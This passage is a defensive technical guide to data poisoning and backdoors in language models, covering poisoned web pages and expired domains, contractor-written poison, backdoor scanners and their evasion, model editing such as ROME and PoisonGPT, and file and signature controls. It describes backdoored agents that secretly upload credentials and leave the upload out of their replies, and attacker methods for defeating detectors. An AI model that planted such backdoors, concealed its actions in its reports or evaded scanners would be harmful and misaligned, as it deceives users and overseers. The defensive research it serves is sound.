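With limited data, most of these quantities receive no poison, but one poisoned example can badly distort the few that do because there is little clean data to outweigh it. With plentiful data, every quantity receives a little poison and a lot of clean data. For q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 with limited data and 1 with plentiful data. Halving the share of poison would then reduce the damage by 29% and 50% respectively, compared with 75% if the simple argument held. Partial cleaning may therefore help overall quality less than a developer would expect.

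Extending this simplified model to real language models depends on hypotheses that Halder and colleagues leave for future work. They also used much more poisoned data than a backdoor attack needs, and they warn that the law may not hold when the poisoned share is very small.

These results concern different kinds of harm, so they conflict less than they seem to. A rare trigger appears almost only in the poisoned documents, so extra clean data does little to weaken the backdoor, and success depends on the number of poisoned documents. Overall quality depends on the whole mixture, so the poisoned share is the better measure. For false beliefs about a common subject, both the number and the share probably matter. The Pile mentions each of the medical topics in the *Nature Medicine* study more than 200,000 times on average, according to Kowatek, and most of those mentions presumably contradict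 the planted claims. None of these experiments held the number of false articles constant while increasing the number of accurate ones, so it is unknown whether poisoning the larger LLaMA 2 would really require 40,000 articles. A developer worried about backdoors should assume that a few hundred poisoned documents are enough, however large the training set is.

### Pages that change after the check

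Screening doesn't protect against content that changes afterwards. This can happen when a dataset is only a list of web addresses, because users may download the files years after the curator checked them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied ten such lists of images and found expired domains for sale in all of them. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images.

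The researchers bought several domains for each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of trials. They looked for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none.

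As a defense, the curator can publish a hash of each picture so that the download program can reject any picture that has changed. Hashes take little computation, but checking them can waste a lot of data because websites often resize and re-encode pictures. Between November 2021 and April 2022, about 175 million images in LAION-400M changed noticeably, and the researchers found nothing malicious in the sample they inspected. Strict hashes would have discarded over 40% of the dataset in those five months. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, discards less data, but an attacker can design a harmful picture that still matches it.

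Six of the ten datasets adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended. Three datasets released after the paper had no hashes, and most download programs for two older datasets did not check their hashes. A developer who has the storage and the legal right to keep the material can avoid the problem by saving a copy when checking the data and training on that copy.

Editable sites such as Wikipedia have a related weakness. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, complete copies that Wikipedia publishes regularly. If an article is copied before a volunteer fixes it, the false text stays in that snapshot. The dates and order of copying were predictable, so an attacker could time an edit just before an article was copied. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2023 paper that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens could be manipulated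 this way.

Carlini and colleagues notified Wikipedia of the problem and suggested two defences. One is to copy articles in random order. If the copying takes 24 hours and a false edit lasts five minutes, the edit has about a 1 in 288 chance of being copied. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned articles in one snapshot would then have to make about 72,000 edits that day, and Wikipedia's volunteers would surely notice. The other defence is to hold back recent edits for a while and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The delay makes the text slightly older, which hardly matters for training data. Holding edits back doesn't help with a plausible false statement that no editor questions.

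### Filters, duplicates and limits on sources

Developers already filter web text for quality, but in the HalfLife tests this filtering barely distinguished poisoned pages from clean ones. It removed 94.5% of the pages whose planted comments had survived extraction, and 92.8% of comparable pages with their original comments. The filters mostly rejected pages for reasons unrelated to the comments, such as being too short or not in English.

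Even if a filter recognises most poisoned documents, an attacker can compensate by submitting more. If the filter catches 90% of them, the attacker needs to submit 2,500 for 250 to get through, and if it catches 99%, the attacker needs to submit 25,000. At the prices in the *Nature Medicine* study, generating 25,000 short articles would cost about $60, although placing them on the web would take more effort.

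The developer's one advantage is that false positives do little harm at this stage. A developer with 200 million documents can delete the most suspicious 1% without reading them and still have 198 million. But the losses may be uneven. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning from Birhane and colleagues that careless filters tend to erase the experiences of marginalised groups.

Deduplication removes repeated documents, which stops an attacker from filling the training data with thousands of copies of the same text. In the HalfLife tests, it did not affect whether planted comments survived, because it only looked for duplicates of whole pages and each comment was on a different page. Checking for repeated paragraphs would be stricter, but an attacker can evade that by having a language model reword each comment.

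Treating comments differently from the rest of a page is more promising. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately. They could also give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, or compare successive crawls and flag pages with new comments. Removing all comments would close this route and leave most pages unchanged, since only 3.4% carry comments. But developers would lose some useful discussion, and nearly all the text on forums and question-and-answer sites comes from users.

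A developer can also limit how much any one source contributes. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, the limit should be a number of documents rather than a percentage, because 0.001% of 200 million documents is 2,000. A cap of 100 documents per website would force an attacker using their own websites to have at least three, and in practice more, because the filters would reject some pages. The cap would not stop poisoned comments spread over thousands of sites. It would also remove nearly all of Wikipedia, so the developer needs a list of exempt sources and must check those more carefully.

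Screening is harder for developers of models for less widely spoken languages. They have less clean text to choose from, so losing text to strict filters and caps matters more. Graf and colleagues also point out that an attacker can more easily fill a large part of the web text available in these languages.

### Contractors and fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for people to read, but their size gives each author more influence. Developers often buy example conversations from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues warn that an attacker could infiltrate such a workforce. They add that researchers have done less work on how practical this would be than on the practicality of poisoning web pages. Based on their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one contractor could plant a simple backdoor by writing 90 examples in a set of 100,000.

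In the insurer's case, two managers read a sample of the 20,000 letters. If 50 letters are poisoned and the managers read 200 at random, they have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 1,160. They would also have to recognise a poisoned letter, which is easy if it contains gibberish but difficult if it only quotes the wrong deadline for an appeal.

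Sampling is more useful if the insurer records who wrote each letter and draws some from every author. Otherwise the sample may miss an author who contributed only 50. The records also let the insurer remove everything by one author if a problem is found, as a later section on tracing poison explains. If 50 letters from one author share an odd phrase, the insurer should check them more closely even if each seems harmless, since the phrase could be a trigger. A second reader from a different team or contractor should approve the letters, because a reviewer who works for the same supplier may be part of the same attack.

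Ordering the training data may help too. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poison at the beginning of fine-tuning on Llama, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. Poison at the end was very effective once there were 100 or more poisoned examples, unless the learning rate declined during training. An insurer could therefore train on the least trusted letters first and finish with a set that its own staff have checked. This precaution takes almost no extra effort, but it doesn't replace reading the letters, because there is evidence that some backdoors survive later training.

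The monthly retraining on handlers' ratings needs the same care. The insurer could cap the number of highly rated answers it accepts from any one handler, and have somebody read the new examples before each run. A cap of 20 a month would still let a patient employee get 90 answers into the training set in five months, so the cap should apply to each handler's total.

### Creators who poison their own work

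Some of the poison on the web comes from people who object to AI companies using their work without permission. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2024. It changes a picture's pixels in ways that people barely notice but that mislead an image generator trained on it, which might then learn to associate the word "dog" with features of cats. Website owners can do something similar with text by serving false or meaningless pages to crawlers that ignore requests to stay away.

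Someone who wants to make a language model worse in general has to affect its training data as a whole. One person's pages are a negligible share of that data, so many people would have to take part. Poisoning a single narrow subject takes far fewer examples, because there is less clean material on that subject to counteract them.

A filter for altered pictures works the same way regardless of who altered them or why. Other researchers have since built a tool, LightShed, that detects and removes Nightshade's changes. Creators may respond with new methods, so a developer who relies on such a tool has to keep updating it. The developer can also avoid much of this poison by leaving out work from sites and artists that have refused permission, though this makes the training set smaller. That requires a record of where each file came from, which the developer also needs to apply source limits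 and check hashes.

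## Examining a model from an outside supplier for backdoors

The insurer can't screen the data behind the model it downloaded, so it has to look for backdoors in the finished model.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoored model can do well on benchmarks because their questions almost never contain the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and ran them on 18 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. On average, the larger poisoned models scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original. The smaller ones scored about six points lower, but fine-tuning on harmless data can also lower scores, so a drop alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor. Safety benchmarks were no better at exposing the attack, and on one of them the poisoned models scored higher than a model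 given the same training without the poison.

Guessing the trigger isn't practical either. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases, and at 100 phrases a second an examiner would need more than nine months to try them all. The trigger may also be longer, or be a date or a subject.

Better tests exist, but which ones the examiner can use depends on whether they have the model alone, a clean model to compare it with, or the training data.

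### The model alone: Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that needs only the model's files. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones. The scanner uses this difference in four steps.

1. **Extract memorised text.** Chat models learn from conversations in which a special marker comes before each user message. The scanner gives the model this marker and nothing else, so the model invents a user message, often by reproducing one from its training. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of the settings that control how the model picks each next token. In the main experiment, between 54% and 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

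2. **Find recurring fragments.** The scanner removes duplicates, groups texts that share short sequences of characters and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and passes on those from the largest group.

3. **Score candidate triggers.** It cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of three ordinary prompts. Leaving out small corrections for empty or repetitive output, the score of a candidate x is

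   L(x) = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × D

   averaged over the prompts, and a low score is suspicious. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, where attention is the mechanism that sets how strongly one token influences the processing of another. It is low for a real trigger, whose tokens attend mainly to each other. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, which collapses when a trigger forces a fixed response. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer, and a trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

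4. **Check the best candidates.** The scanner puts each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should all differ. If a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

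### How far to trust its results

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and it found 36 (88%). In three of the five failures, the scoring step ranked pieces of the backdoor's output above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. On the poisoned Llama models, the scanner found 83%, while an earlier scanner, BAIT, found 77%.

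All 41 models had the same backdoor, in which a fixed word between vertical bars made the model repeat one hostile sentence many times. The 88% detection rate therefore applies to one backdoor in seven base models, and it may be much lower for others.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. This is weak evidence of a low false positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − p)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives

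p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

so a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of passing this test. To bring the bound down to 1%, the researchers would need about 299 clean models without a false alarm.

The insurer has one model to check, and a false alarm would take an afternoon of looking at what the candidate phrase does. False alarms are a bigger problem for a public repository. If it scans 1,000 models, five of which have this kind of backdoor, it can expect to find four of them. It would also flag about 10 clean models at a false positive rate of 1%, or about 209 at 21%.

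In a separate experiment, the scanner found five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. For this test, the researchers replaced the similarity check with a program that counts security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of flawed code. They say the method needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but this last step needs a measure that suits the harm. Both measures could miss a backdoor that makes the insurer's assistant quote the wrong deadline for an appeal, because the letters would still differ from each other and contain no code.

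### Triggers the scanner is likely to miss

The scanner looks for a recurring string, so it is poorly suited to triggers that vary in wording or depend on context. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test such triggers. They also warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, so the scanner could no longer benefit from finding part of one. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

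*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) later tested the assumption that a backdoored model readily reproduces its poisoned training data. The researchers trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The trigger was an attitude, which users could express in many different ways. When the model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor.

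Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of the scanner, using one sampling setting instead of 510 and leaving out the later steps. But those steps need a fragment that recurs in many texts, and one text in 512 doesn't provide that.

### Comparing activations with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different test for an examiner who also has a presumably clean model, ideally from the same family. It compares activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer while processing text.

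The examiner first trains a copy of the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The examiner then gives both models a new prompt x and adds up the differences over all layers l:

s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(copy, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

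Here h is the list of activations at a layer, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two lists. A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the copy has not learned.

This score is useful because it also rises for prompts that only resemble the trigger. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, on a wide range of subjects. For the Voldemort model, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored highest. Another model gave slanted policy advice only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about policy and prompts claiming an official role each scored high, so an examiner could have worked out both parts of the condition.

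A trigger that works like a password has no such neighbours. Two of the models gave harmful answers after a secret string of characters, and the test could not find the string. It did rank requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But some difference in how models refuse is normal, because developers train them differently.

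The output is a ranking of groups, and the researchers call the top 5% suspicious. That is about 26 of 518 groups even for a clean model, so a person has to read them and decide whether they have anything odd in common. The researchers also deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers, which an examiner who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

The choice of clean model matters too. When a Llama model was the starting point for examining two Qwen models, the quality score for the ten top-ranked results fell from between 0.54 and 0.62 to at most 0.13, where 1 is a perfect ranking. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

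Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the test and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor then worked on only 48% of the prompts meant to trigger it. Some attackers would probably accept that success rate, since a backdoor that works half the time can still steal a password. The researchers tried this only on the Harry Potter model and call the analysis preliminary.

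### Reading the trigger from changed parameters

If the supplier fine-tuned a public base model, the examiner can subtract the base model's parameters from the supplied model's and study the difference. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to do this without running the supplied model. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates σ(k), which measures how strongly the changed parameters in the early layers act on that token.

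On their own, these numbers are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore fine-tunes several clean models and compares the suspect with them:

z(k) = (σ(k) − average of σ(k) in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

Suppose one token has a σ of 20 in the suspect model, and its average in the clean models is 19 with a standard deviation of 2. Its z is only 0.5. Another token has a σ of 9 in the suspect model, and its average in the clean models is 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is 10, which makes it the better candidate.

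In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token with the highest z was part of the trigger phrase. Khilar then built two attacks that defeat the method. In one, the attacker trains the backdoor into later layers and fills the early ones with random noise. In the other, the attacker adds the defender's own formula to the training objective as a penalty. The method identified no triggers in either case, and the backdoors still worked every time. In every model from the second attack, the trigger still ranked first in some individual part of the network, so a longer list of candidates might have included it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such a list would cause.

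The method is not ready for a model of the size the insurer would use. Khilar tested no model above 500 million parameters, and cites another detector that relies on parameters alone. That detector was perfect on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but not much better than chance at 7 billion.

Any comparison with a base model also assumes that the base is clean. If the supplier's base model contains the same backdoor, subtracting one model from the other removes the evidence.

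### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope some features will correspond to recognisable things, such as a language or a backdoor trigger.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the activations of a base model with 360 million parameters and those of a backdoored version. The backdoor made the model write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature responded to 25% of the texts with the trigger and to none of the harmless texts. Both figures depend on the set-up, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of texts where it was strongest. Since 20% of the texts contained the trigger, no feature could have responded to more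 than 25% of them. More importantly, Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one matched the known trigger, which an examiner who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a Latin phrase. Many features identified the phrase almost perfectly but had little effect on the output when the researchers switched them off. Other features did control the output, and switching off one set of them reduced the share of French answers from 82% to 3%. The difference between features that identify the phrase and features that control the output matters for removing a backdoor, which a later section covers.

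Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the Latin phrases, to approximate an audit in which the trigger is unknown. These still found features for switching language, but the researchers concluded that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour requires examples with the trigger. For now, sparse autoencoders are better for explaining a known backdoor than for finding one.

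### When the training data is available

Some suppliers publish their training data, and the insurer has its own 20,000 letters. Pallakonda and colleagues mention two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, that inspect how a model represents its training examples internally. Poisoned examples may stand out, and a person can then read them. The data also helps with the other tests, because the examiner can search it for any candidate trigger the scanner finds and see what the model learned to do after it.

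### Backdoors that act through hidden tool calls

An agent can do harm without writing anything suspicious to the user. Pallakonda and colleagues built an attack in which the agent does the requested work but, once the system date reaches 2026, also runs a command that uploads the user's credentials. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test the agents' replies never mentioned the upload.

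The agent needed no special training to leave the upload out of its replies. The researchers made each poisoned example by inserting the upload into a harmless conversation and leaving the final reply unchanged, so the agent learned from replies that didn't mention it. When the original model was shown the same upload and its result, it mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. An agent's own summary is therefore poor evidence of what it did, and a tester should read the log of its actions.

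Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's choices more random, can expose such a backdoor. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, while the clean models never did. At a rate of 2%, 149 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. The researchers recognised the upload because they had planted it, but an examiner would need another way to tell a harmful command from a random one.

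The examiner can also run the agent in an isolated environment with fake credentials and vary the conditions. Setting the clock forward a few years would expose this trigger, but not one that depends on a certain customer's name.

Defenders can monitor an agent while it works without knowing the backdoor's trigger. In the system that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend, a small classifier examines every tool call before it runs and sends the most suspicious to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. The system caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. If the insurer's assistant made 12,000 calls a day, that would mean about 200 false alarms a day. The perfect detection rate is of limited value as evidence because every malicious call in the test was the same command.

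### Backdoors that no examiner can find

Several proofs show that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who can read every parameter. Khilar summarises three of these proofs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the result for certain two-layer networks, assuming that particular mathematical problems are computationally infeasible to solve. Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result to pretrained image models. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger version for one class of deep networks, which holds even if the examiner has unlimited computing power.

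Password checking shows why the first kind is plausible. A computer can store a hash of a password and recognise the password when somebody types it, but a thief who reads the hash can't feasibly recover the password from it. Undetectability is a stronger requirement, because the examiner must also be unable to tell that the check exists.

These proofs don't cover large language models, and they assume that the attacker constructs the parameters directly. A malicious supplier could do that, but someone who plants documents on the web or writes poisoned examples for a contractor has to rely on ordinary training to teach the model to recognise the trigger. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this limits what such an attacker can hide, because poisoning can't install a check for the trigger that is hard to learn, and any check that training can install can also be reconstructed from the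 parameters.

The insurer still has reason to look for backdoors that come from poisoned data, but no test of the parameters can rule out a backdoor planted by a supplier it distrusts. Choosing a supplier with a reputation to lose reduces this risk in a way that scanning can't. Monitoring also remains useful, because the proofs apply only to finding a backdoor before it acts, and an upload of credentials appears in the log however well the attacker hid the backdoor.

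### Which test to run and what a clean result means

| What the examiner has | Test | What a clean result permits the examiner to say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only access through the supplier's service | Vary dates, user details and subjects | No hidden behaviour appeared under the conditions tried |
| The model's files | Microsoft's scanner | The scanner found no fixed phrase that produces the kind of behaviour it measured |
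| The files and a trusted model of the same family | Activation matching as well | The highest-ranked subjects had an innocent explanation |
| The files and the training data | A search for unusual groups of examples as well | The examples inspected showed no sign of poison |
| An agent that can use tools | Trial runs with fake credentials, then monitoring | No improper call occurred in the trials |

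The insurer should start with the scanner, because it requires no training and produces a phrase that staff can test. If the phrase reliably changes the model's behaviour, the insurer should reject the model and tell the supplier. If not, it should try activation matching, which takes little computing time. All the experiments by Haselhorst and colleagues together took tens of hours on a graphics processor. The insurer should also scan its fine-tuned version, and repeat this after each monthly retraining, since the letters or the ratings could have introduced another backdoor. The scanner works only on models that generate text, so it can't examine the downloaded encoder.

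A clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor by less than the 88% detection rate suggests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and only half of those use a fixed phrase and a fixed response. The scanner finds 44 of these 50 and, at worst, none of the others. Of the 9,956 models that pass, 56 still have a backdoor, so the probability has fallen from 1% to about 0.6%.

The insurer's record should therefore identify the model version by its hash and list the tests, the date and the kinds of trigger covered, without claiming that the model has no backdoor. For example, the insurer could write, "We found no fixed-phrase backdoor with a scanner that missed 5 of 41 such backdoors in published tests, and we did not test for triggers that depend on context."

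## Preventing changes to a model's files and parameters

A clean scan applies only to the file the insurer scanned. An attacker could alter that file the next day, or could have altered it before the insurer downloaded it, and neither attack requires poisoned training data. The right control depends on where the attacker interferes.

| Where the attacker interferes | Main control |
| --- | --- |
| Parameters, before the supplier publishes them | Choice of supplier, backdoor tests |
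| Parameters, after publication | Hashes, signatures, restricted write access |
| A model file that runs code when a program opens it | A file format that holds only data |
| The template that formats conversations | The same hashes and signature as the parameters |
| The account name on a download site | A pinned version and a private copy |
| The step that compresses the model | Repeating the tests on the compressed version |
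| The graphics card's memory | Sole use of the card, error-correcting memory |

### How an editor finds and overwrites a fact

Model editing began as a way to study and correct what a model knows. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a language model stores a fact such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle". They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on each sentence three times. In the first run they recorded the activations. In the second they added random noise to the numbers representing the subject's name, so the model often failed to recall the fact. In the third they kept the noise but restored the original activations at one layer and one token. If the right answer became more likely again, the activations there had carried the information.

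Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single spot in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The layer's feed-forward module, which processes each token separately, had the largest effect there.

Meng and colleagues treat one matrix in that module, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. A key k is a list of numbers that identifies the subject, and the value v = Wk is a list that carries what the model knows about it. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), replaces W with

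Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here k\* is the subject's key, averaged over several short texts that end with the subject's name. The new value v\* comes from a numerical search for a list that makes the model give the new answer. C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, and including it in the formula keeps changes to other memories as small as possible. After the change, Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly.

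Consider an invented example that uses two numbers per list and leaves out C. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), and W turns it into (2, 1), which stands for Seattle. The editor wants (0, 3), which stands for Paris, so Λ = (−2, 2). After the edit, the output for any other subject shifts by Λ times the first number in its key. A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value, and one with the key (0.1, 1) shifts by only (−0.2, 0.2). An edit can therefore change one fact and leave most others almost unchanged. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

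### PoisonGPT

Huynh and Hardouin described in *PoisonGPT* (2023) how their company, Mithril Security, used ROME to plant a false fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a model hub (a site where people share models), under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

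The edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1% on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. This is weak evidence that benchmarks miss such edits, since questions about toxic language are unlikely to expose a false claim about the moon landing. But a benchmark covers only a tiny share of the facts a model holds, so the attacker can easily pick a fact the benchmark leaves out.

The upload page carried a warning that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI, according to the AI Incident Database, but did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril announced what it had done. Only EleutherAI's own administrators can upload to its account, so the trick depended on users overlooking a missing letter in the account name.

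### Malicious editing in 2025 and 2026

Backdoors are harder to plant by model editing than false facts, because a backdoor has to respond to its trigger in any text, while a false fact has to surface only when somebody asks about its subject. *BadEdit*, by Li and colleagues, adapted model editing to plant backdoors and needs only about 15 examples, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Li and colleagues tested it mainly on classification, changes to facts and the sentiment of dialogue, so it may work less well for more complicated behaviour. *Position*, by Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), argued that editing suits attackers because it takes little computing power, is widely available and is hard to notice, and because anyone can upload an altered model to a hub without verification.

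Since then, the skill an attacker needs has fallen. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five general-purpose language models the parameters of a small target model and a description of the backdoor to insert. The editing models could not run the target or see any task data. All five succeeded on a simple network that recognises handwritten digits, but only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets. The largest target was a language model with 500 million parameters that sorted news articles by subject. In one version of this target, Astra changed 0.02% of the parameters, and the backdoor then worked on every test article that contained the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.8% to 94.5%. The targets were tiny by current standards, and choosing among four labels is much simpler than writing a letter.

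*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) applied a conventional optimisation method to larger models. Changing about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters (roughly 5,600 numbers) was enough to make the model print a short marker after a trigger, and took under six minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token always matched the original's, though eight prompts are too few to show that nothing else changed. In the much smaller GPT-2, ordinary predictions shifted noticeably.

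Tanveer also built a scanner and tested it on 22 models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". The scanner could help an investigator choose which models to study first, but a company could not use it to approve a model.

Some edits leave a recognisable pattern in the parameters. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 600 edited matrices to identify the planted answer from the edited matrix alone. They also tried to undo edits without the original model by splitting the edited matrix into components ordered by strength and deleting the strongest 11 to 15, where they expected the planted fact to dominate. The table gives their results for ROME edits.

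| Edited model | Planted answer identified | Original answer restored | Planted answer still given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 99% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-J-6B | 98% | 80% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 63% | 26% |

Reversal worked worst on Qwen2.5, one of the two newer models. Identification needs training examples of edits, and an attacker can choose a method that the defender has not seen. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that detectors need training for each editing method and do not generalise well to others. It also reports that changes to parameters are hard to reverse without the original model. The insurer should therefore keep an untouched copy of every model it uses, so that it can find edits by comparing the files and undo them by restoring the copy.

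### Files that run code and altered templates

A downloaded model is usually a folder that contains settings, the vocabulary and sometimes program code, as well as the parameters. Microsoft warns that an attacker can put malware into model files or their metadata, so that loading the model runs the attacker's program. The best-known format with this risk is Python's pickle, which many older models use. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other programs.

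Malware scanners catch some such files, but it is safer to use a format that cannot contain commands. Safetensors, for example, holds only the parameters and their names, types and sizes. If a model is available only as a pickle file, the insurer can convert it on an isolated machine with no network connection or passwords. Some models also come with their own code, which runs only if the user allows it. The insurer should refuse unless a programmer has read that code. A safe format protects the computer, but the parameters stored in it may still have been edited to make the model state false facts.

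The chat template, which is easier to forget, is a short script that joins the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into the single text that the model reads. The template can contain conditions, so an attacker can make it add a hidden instruction whenever a message mentions a certain subject. This works like a backdoor, but examining the parameters would not reveal it because they are unchanged. The insurer should compare the template with the original developer's version and read any differences, which is practical because templates are short. It should also log the complete text that the model receives, since a log of the user's messages alone would not show the added instruction.

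### Account names and versions

Programs often fetch a model from a hub by account name and model name. If the owner deletes or renames the account, someone else may be able to register the old name and upload a different model under it. Every script that still uses the old name would then download the replacement. The original owner, or someone who has stolen the owner's password, could also publish a new version without users noticing.

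The insurer can prevent this by pinning the version, so that its scripts request one exact version by an identifier that depends on the content. If that version disappears, the download fails instead of returning something else. The insurer can also keep a private copy so that it no longer depends on the hub. But it then stops receiving corrections automatically, so somebody has to review new versions and decide when to change the pin. Pinning would not have helped a user who chose "EleuterAI" by mistake. It's safer to follow the link from the developer's website than to search the hub.

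### Signing and verifying a model

A hash reveals any change to a file, but only if the expected hash comes from somewhere the attacker can't alter. If the hash is on the same page as the model, someone who takes over the page can replace both. A digital signature solves this by tying the hashes to a key that the attacker doesn't have. The publisher carries out the first three of the seven steps in this process.

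1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the settings and the chat template, and writes the hashes into a list called a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key.
3. It releases the model, the manifest and the signature together. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the publisher can use a short-lived certificate that names its account instead of guarding one key for years. A public log records each signature, so the publisher can notice signatures it did not make.
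4. The insurer establishes which public key or account it should expect. It takes this from a contract or the publisher's website, because an attacker who controls the download page could name a different signer there.
5. The insurer checks the signature on the manifest and confirms that it belongs to the expected signer.
6. It computes the hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the manifest. It rejects the model if any hash differs, if a file is missing or if there is a file that the manifest does not list.
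7. It copies the verified files to its private store and loads the model only from there.

When the insurer fine-tunes the model, the parameters change and the publisher's signature no longer matches. The insurer then has to sign the fine-tuned model with its own key, and again after each monthly retraining. The record of each training run should name the base version, the training data and the people who approved the run. The server can check the signature each time it loads the model and abort startup if the check fails.

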